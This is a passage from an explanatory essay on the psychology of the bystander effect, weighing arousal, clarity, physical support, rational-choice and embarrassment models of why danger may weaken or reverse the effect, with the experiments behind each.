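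Their own study reconstructs in detail what bystanders did in May 2020 while a Minneapolis police officer, Derek Chauvin, knelt on Floyd's neck. Levine and colleagues combined footage from phones, street cameras and the officers' body cameras. They found that bystanders made 205 spoken interventions in just under 12 minutes, 177 directed at the police and 28 at Floyd. The bystanders did not know Floyd or one another. They warned that Floyd could not breathe and questioned, instructed and sometimes insulted the officers, but could not make them stop.

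The crowd in those recordings was clearly not apathetic. But the case cannot show whether being with others made each person more or less likely to speak up, because nobody can know what each would have done if they had come across the arrest alone.

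## Why would danger make company matter less?

Fischer and colleagues proposed three reasons other people might inhibit a bystander less in a dangerous emergency. Danger arouses people more strongly, other bystanders can offer physical support, and some emergencies end only when several people act together. All three could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about who helps.

### Arousal

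In the arousal-cost-reward model, which Piliavin, Dovidio, Gaertner and Clark published in 1981, a bystander who sees somebody in distress becomes aroused, for example with a faster heartbeat. The arousal is stronger when the victim's need is clear, severe and prolonged. If the bystander attributes his arousal to the victim's distress, it feels unpleasant and he wants to reduce it, which he can do by helping. He weighs the costs of helping, such as injury, embarrassment and lost time, against the costs of doing nothing, such as guilt, blame and continuing to feel upset. Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, point out that these costs are mainly emotional and that the weighing may not be conscious.

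Danger should make an emergency easier to recognise, so bystanders' arousal starts sooner and rises further. It also makes the consequences of doing nothing worse, because the victim may be seriously harmed. Urschler cites a 2006 study by Greitemeyer, Fischer and two colleagues in which people recognised highly dangerous emergencies faster than less dangerous ones and felt more personally responsible for acting.

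But danger also raises the cost of helping, so the model doesn't predict more help in every serious emergency. In 1972 Piliavin and Piliavin had a confederate collapse in the subway, and 95% of people helped when he wasn't bleeding but only 65% when he was. Blood presumably made the emergency look more serious, but it also deterred people. Because the model can explain either an increase or a decrease in helping, it is hard to test without measuring arousal and costs separately.

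The best evidence for the role of arousal comes from experiments that Gaertner and Dovidio published in 1977. They staged an accident in which a stack of chairs fell on a confederate, and participants with higher heart rates helped more often. That result alone could mean that people's hearts speed up once they have decided to help. In a similar emergency, however, the experimenters gave participants a pill. Only 55% of those told that it would arouse them helped, compared with 85% of those told that it would not. People who could attribute their pounding hearts to the pill had less reason to think that helping would calm them. Conversely, other researchers found that arousal from exercise, fear or erotic films increased helping when people attributed it to the victim's need.

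These experiments show that arousal can increase helping, but it should do so for people who are alone as well as for people in company. If arousal multiplies everybody's odds of helping by the same amount, and a lone person's chance of helping rises from 75% to 95%, the chance for a person in company might rise from 61% to 91%. The gap shrinks from 14 percentage points to 4, but only because nearly everyone now helps. The odds ratio is still 0.53, so other people inhibit each bystander as much as before.

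A ceiling effect cannot explain the results of *The unresponsive bystander*, the 2006 video experiment. Only about half of the lone participants helped, which left plenty of room for an increase, yet the more dangerous attacker increased helping only among participants who were with a confederate. One could defend the arousal model by supposing that, for people alone, fear of the large attacker cancelled out the extra arousal. But participants with a confederate saw the same attacker, and it isn't obvious why a confederate who shrugged would have made them less afraid of him.

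Johnson, Gaertner and Dovidio (1978), in *The Subtlety of White Racism*, measured arousal in people who were alone and people who had company. They mainly wanted to know whether White women would help Black and White victims equally. Each participant thought she was in a study of extrasensory perception and wore a transmitter that recorded her heart rate. She was either alone or with three passive confederates when a woman in another room remarked that a stack of chairs looked unsteady, then screamed that it was falling on her. In one experiment participants only heard the accident, and in the other they also saw it on a television screen.

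In the television experiment, heart rates rose more among women with companions than among women who were alone, but the women with companions were slower to help. Among the women who were alone, those whose heart rates rose more helped faster, with correlations of around −0.7. Among those with companions, the correlations were in the opposite direction but were not reliable. The groups had only about ten women each, and the difference in arousal did not appear in the first ten seconds, so it may have come from sitting longer without acting. Still, a lack of arousal does not explain why the women with companions were slower. If anything in the model does, it is the costs, since a person with three companions may feel less guilty about staying in her chair.

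Strong feelings can also make people less helpful. In the three experiments of *Racing to help* (2008), as the staged emergency became more severe, White participants helped Black victims more slowly and less well relative to White victims. Participants also felt high levels of aversion in the severe emergencies with Black victims. The arousal-cost-reward model can explain this, because helping is only one way to escape an unpleasant feeling, but the results make it much less certain that more arousal leads to more helping.

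### Clarity

Fischer and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that people recognise a dangerous emergency sooner and more clearly. This could weaken the bystander effect even if arousal played no part. Only bystanders in company can be misled by other people's calm, so a clearer emergency should mainly increase helping among people in company. Their rate of helping should rise to about that of people alone, as it did in the 2006 experiment.

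Clarity can also remove the bystander effect when the helper is in no danger. In Clark and Word's 1972 experiment, a fallen caretaker's groans made the emergency clear enough to do so. Solomon, Solomon and Stone (1978) ran one field study and three laboratory studies for *Helping as a Function of Number of Bystanders and Ambiguity of Emergency*, and also found that the number of bystanders mattered more when the emergency was more ambiguous.

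The experiment with the falling chairs fits this pattern. When participants only heard the accident, everyone who was alone helped, compared with 68% of those with passive confederates. When they also saw it, 100% and 90% helped, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. But company still slowed people down. Every participant who saw a White victim's accident helped, but they took an average of 17 seconds to reach the door in company and 8 seconds alone. According to Johnson and colleagues, Clark and Word also reported, with some equivocation, that company affected response times even when the accident was unambiguous. So in a clear emergency other people may delay help without preventing it, and an experiment that records only whether people help would not detect the delay.

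It is less certain that clarity works by removing pluralistic ignorance. Johnson and colleagues asked participants to rate the victim's injury from 1 (not hurt) to 7 (very seriously hurt), and to guess how the other bystanders, who were confederates, would rate it. Participants who had only heard the crash guessed about 1.6, while those who had seen it guessed about 3.8. But among those who had only heard it, participants in company did not themselves rate the injury reliably lower than participants who had been alone. They seem to have believed that the others saw no emergency, but not to have fully shared that view. That looks more like pressure to conform, or fear of looking foolish, than a mistake about what had happened. The evidence is weak, though, because participants gave their ratings after the experimenter had assured them that the victim was unhurt.

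Clarity doesn't fully explain the 2006 experiment either. A large man hitting a woman isn't obviously a much clearer emergency than a slight man doing so. Clarity also only removes a source of inhibition, which can't make people in company *more* helpful than people alone. If the bystander effect reverses in some dangerous emergencies, the presence of other bystanders must somehow encourage people to help.

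### Physical support

Fischer and colleagues thought that other bystanders could provide physical support in a dangerous emergency. A person who tries to stop a fight may get hit, and is safer with others nearby who could step in. They found a smaller bystander effect when the other bystanders were all men, when they were not strangers, and when they were naive participants rather than passive confederates or people present only virtually. They argued that the bystander could expect more support in each of these cases.

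The difference between naive bystanders and confederates may have another explanation. A confederate told to do nothing keeps signalling that nothing is wrong, while a naive participant may look alarmed, ask what the noise was or get up first. This would make the bystander effect smaller with naive bystanders even in an emergency where nobody needs protection. Virtual bystanders could help decide between the two explanations, because someone heard only over an intercom can neither offer protection nor show a calm face. They should inhibit people about as much as passive confederates do if support explains the difference, but less if misleading calm does.

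Acquaintances may also matter for reasons other than physical strength. Ng and Clifton describe a 1985 study by Harada in which bystanders who knew each other helped less than strangers did when the situation was ambiguous, but more when it was clear. The task was to search for a lost contact lens, which takes little strength. Perhaps people trust a friend's reaction more than a stranger's, whether the friend seems calm or alarmed.

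Urschler cites a 1971 experiment by Horowitz as evidence for physical support. Participants who believed they were among members of a competent service group helped more often than people alone, while those who believed they were among a random collection of people showed the usual bystander effect. But Ng and Clifton class the experiment among medical emergencies, where there is no attacker to fight off. Members of a service group may help because they think the others expect it, which fits the title of Horowitz's paper, *The effect of group norms on bystander intervention*.

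Levine and Crowther's *The Responsive Bystander* (2008) provides a better test because it varied both the size of the group and who was in it. In the first of its four experiments, participants considered a scene of street violence. Larger groups made them less willing to intervene among strangers but more willing among friends, which is what one would expect if friends offered support. In a later experiment, women helped a female victim more as the number of women in the group grew. Men intervened more when more women were present, but not when more men were. If physical strength were the main reason company encourages people, extra men should have had the larger effect. The results make more sense if people respond to what they share with the other bystanders and the victim, and to what they think those bystanders expect. The fourth experiment measured real helping and found the same pattern.

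More capable company can also make people less willing to help. In *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest*, Kono, Takaishi and colleagues (2024) asked 1,088 people in Japan to imagine that somebody had collapsed at a railway station. 33.5% were willing to use a defibrillator when no staff were in view, compared with 27.4% when they could see station staff or security guards. Their willingness to run and call for help stayed at about 74% either way. Competence may not be the whole reason, since kiosk workers lowered willingness to use the defibrillator almost as much as guards did, to 27.9%. The emergency was also imagined, so people might act differently in a real one.

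Even so, competent company might discourage a bystander from helping in a cardiac arrest but encourage him to step into a fight. One possible reason is that a trained person can use a defibrillator alone, so a guard can take a passenger's place. In a fight, a bystander may be able to step in only if someone else helps.

### When one helper isn't enough

Fischer and colleagues' rational-choice explanation starts from this difference. A bystander considers what helping would cost, what it would achieve and how likely others are to act. Suppose first that one helper is enough. Each bystander values the victim's rescue at *b* and would pay a cost *c* to carry it out, so he would rather that somebody else did it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If each of the others does nothing with probability *q*, helping and waiting are equally attractive when

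c = b × qⁿ⁻¹,

where *n* is the number of bystanders. If everyone reasons in this way, each helps with probability 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). When the cost is a quarter of the benefit, a lone bystander always helps, each of two helps with a probability of 75%, and each of five with a probability of 29%. Rational people can therefore produce a bystander effect without misreading the emergency or fearing embarrassment.

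Now suppose that stopping an attacker takes two people. A bystander who steps in alone achieves nothing and pays a high cost, c₁, while two who act together rescue the victim at a lower cost, c₂, to each. If he thinks that his companion will join him with probability *p*, stepping in is worthwhile when

p(b − c₂) > (1 − p)c₁.

Suppose stopping a fight takes two people and has a benefit of 10, while the harm to a bystander is 8 if he steps in alone and 2 if a companion joins him. He should step in if his companion is more likely than not to follow. Without a companion, he should stay out and perhaps call the police. Company increases helping here, so this account can explain a true reversal of the bystander effect. It also explains why friends would encourage helping more than strangers, since people can better predict what their friends will do.

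Rational choice does not explain Fischer's own experiments very well. In the 2006 study the other bystander had just shrugged at the trouble, so a rational participant would not have counted on him. The bystander in Fischer and Greitemeyer's staged bicycle theft was passive too. Passive company should be of little use against a dangerous opponent, but in these experiments helping in company rose with danger. Perhaps participants expected even a passive person to join in once they had made the first move, or thought that an attacker would be less likely to hit them in front of a witness. An experimenter could check by asking participants what they expected the other person to do, or by having the confederate signal beforehand whether he would help.

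Rational choice is a more plausible explanation for the street fights filmed in Copenhagen, where about three peacemakers were usually enough. Up to that number, each extra person makes it safer for the others to act, but any further person can leave the work to them. The presence of others could then encourage people to intervene in a small group and discourage them in a large one.

### An unsettled mechanism

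Fischer and colleagues described their results only as "consistent with" the arousal-cost-reward model, and their meta-analysis did not measure arousal. A smaller bystander effect doesn't even show that danger made anyone more helpful, because the effect would also shrink if danger discouraged people who were alone from helping.

Fischer treated the matter as open. In 2012 he began a four-year project, *Psychological processes of the bystander effect in dangerous and non-dangerous helping situations*, with a grant from the DFG, Germany's main research funding body. The project description lists the processes behind the effect as unresolved for both kinds of situation. It proposes seven experiments to investigate these processes and to examine a further question about emergencies with no physical victim. When the project ended in 2016, Urschler still thought there was too little evidence about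 the process in dangerous emergencies. He did not know whether experimenters could induce pluralistic ignorance, diffusion of responsibility and evaluation apprehension separately.

Urschler, Fischer and Kessler (2024), in *Standing-up against moral violations*, later tested whether people help more in severe situations because they accept higher costs. They found partial support, but saying you would accept a high cost to help is almost the same as saying you would help, so the two answers are bound to correlate. Their first experiment asked 290 students about imagined situations that differed in severity, whether the victim was to blame, and whether the victim was a sibling or an acquaintance. It did not vary the presence of other bystanders, so it could not show why danger would make them matter less. When the victim was blameless, the students were slightly less willing to intervene against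 three right-wing attackers (an average rating of 5.68) than to help with a less severe problem (5.99) or in the most severe situation (6.17). Danger to the helper and severity for the victim may therefore need separate explanations.

Some neuroscientists doubt that inaction is a decision. They think an emergency first triggers personal distress, which makes people freeze or try to get away. Sympathy, which moves people to help, arises more slowly. Other bystanders increase the distress, especially in people who are prone to it. This could explain why the women with passive confederates had faster heart rates but were slower to help. It fits the meta-analysis less well, because danger should also increase distress and so strengthen the bystander effect.

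Ng and Clifton's mathematical model returns to evaluation apprehension. A bystander thinks that each person who might judge him has a probability *r* of disapproving if he acts. With *N* bystanders and a victim who may also object, the chance that at least one person disapproves is

s = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

A bystander acts if the expected pride outweighs the expected embarrassment, which happens when 1 − s > sx, where *x* is how bad embarrassment feels relative to how good pride feels. Studies of monetary gains and losses suggest that *x* averages about 2. If *r* is 0.12 and *x* varies widely around 2 from person to person, about 97% of lone bystanders act, compared with 66% of people in groups of three and 43% in groups of five. If *x* varies less, the share who act falls far more steeply with group size than it does in real experiments.

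Ng and Clifton designed the model for ambiguous situations without physical danger, but it suggests another way clarity could weaken the bystander effect. Suppose an emergency is so obvious that *r* falls to 0.02. About 99% of people in groups of five would then act, while the rate for lone bystanders, nearly all of whom were already acting, would hardly change. Pluralistic ignorance predicts the same pattern, so finding that pattern would not show which process was responsible. Ng and Clifton also acknowledge that their model leaves out physical harm to people who help. If the risk of injury falls quickly enough as others join in, they note, the bystander effect may disappear or reverse.

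Ng and Clifton collected data from 42 studies to compare with the model. A bystander effect seemed plausible in the non-dangerous situations but was not clear in emergencies. Most of the studies used only two or three group sizes, too few to distinguish fear of embarrassment from diffusion of responsibility, since both predict that helping falls as the group grows. However, Ng and Clifton note that people are also less likely to take a free coupon for themselves when others are present, which diffusion of responsibility cannot explain because nobody needs their help.
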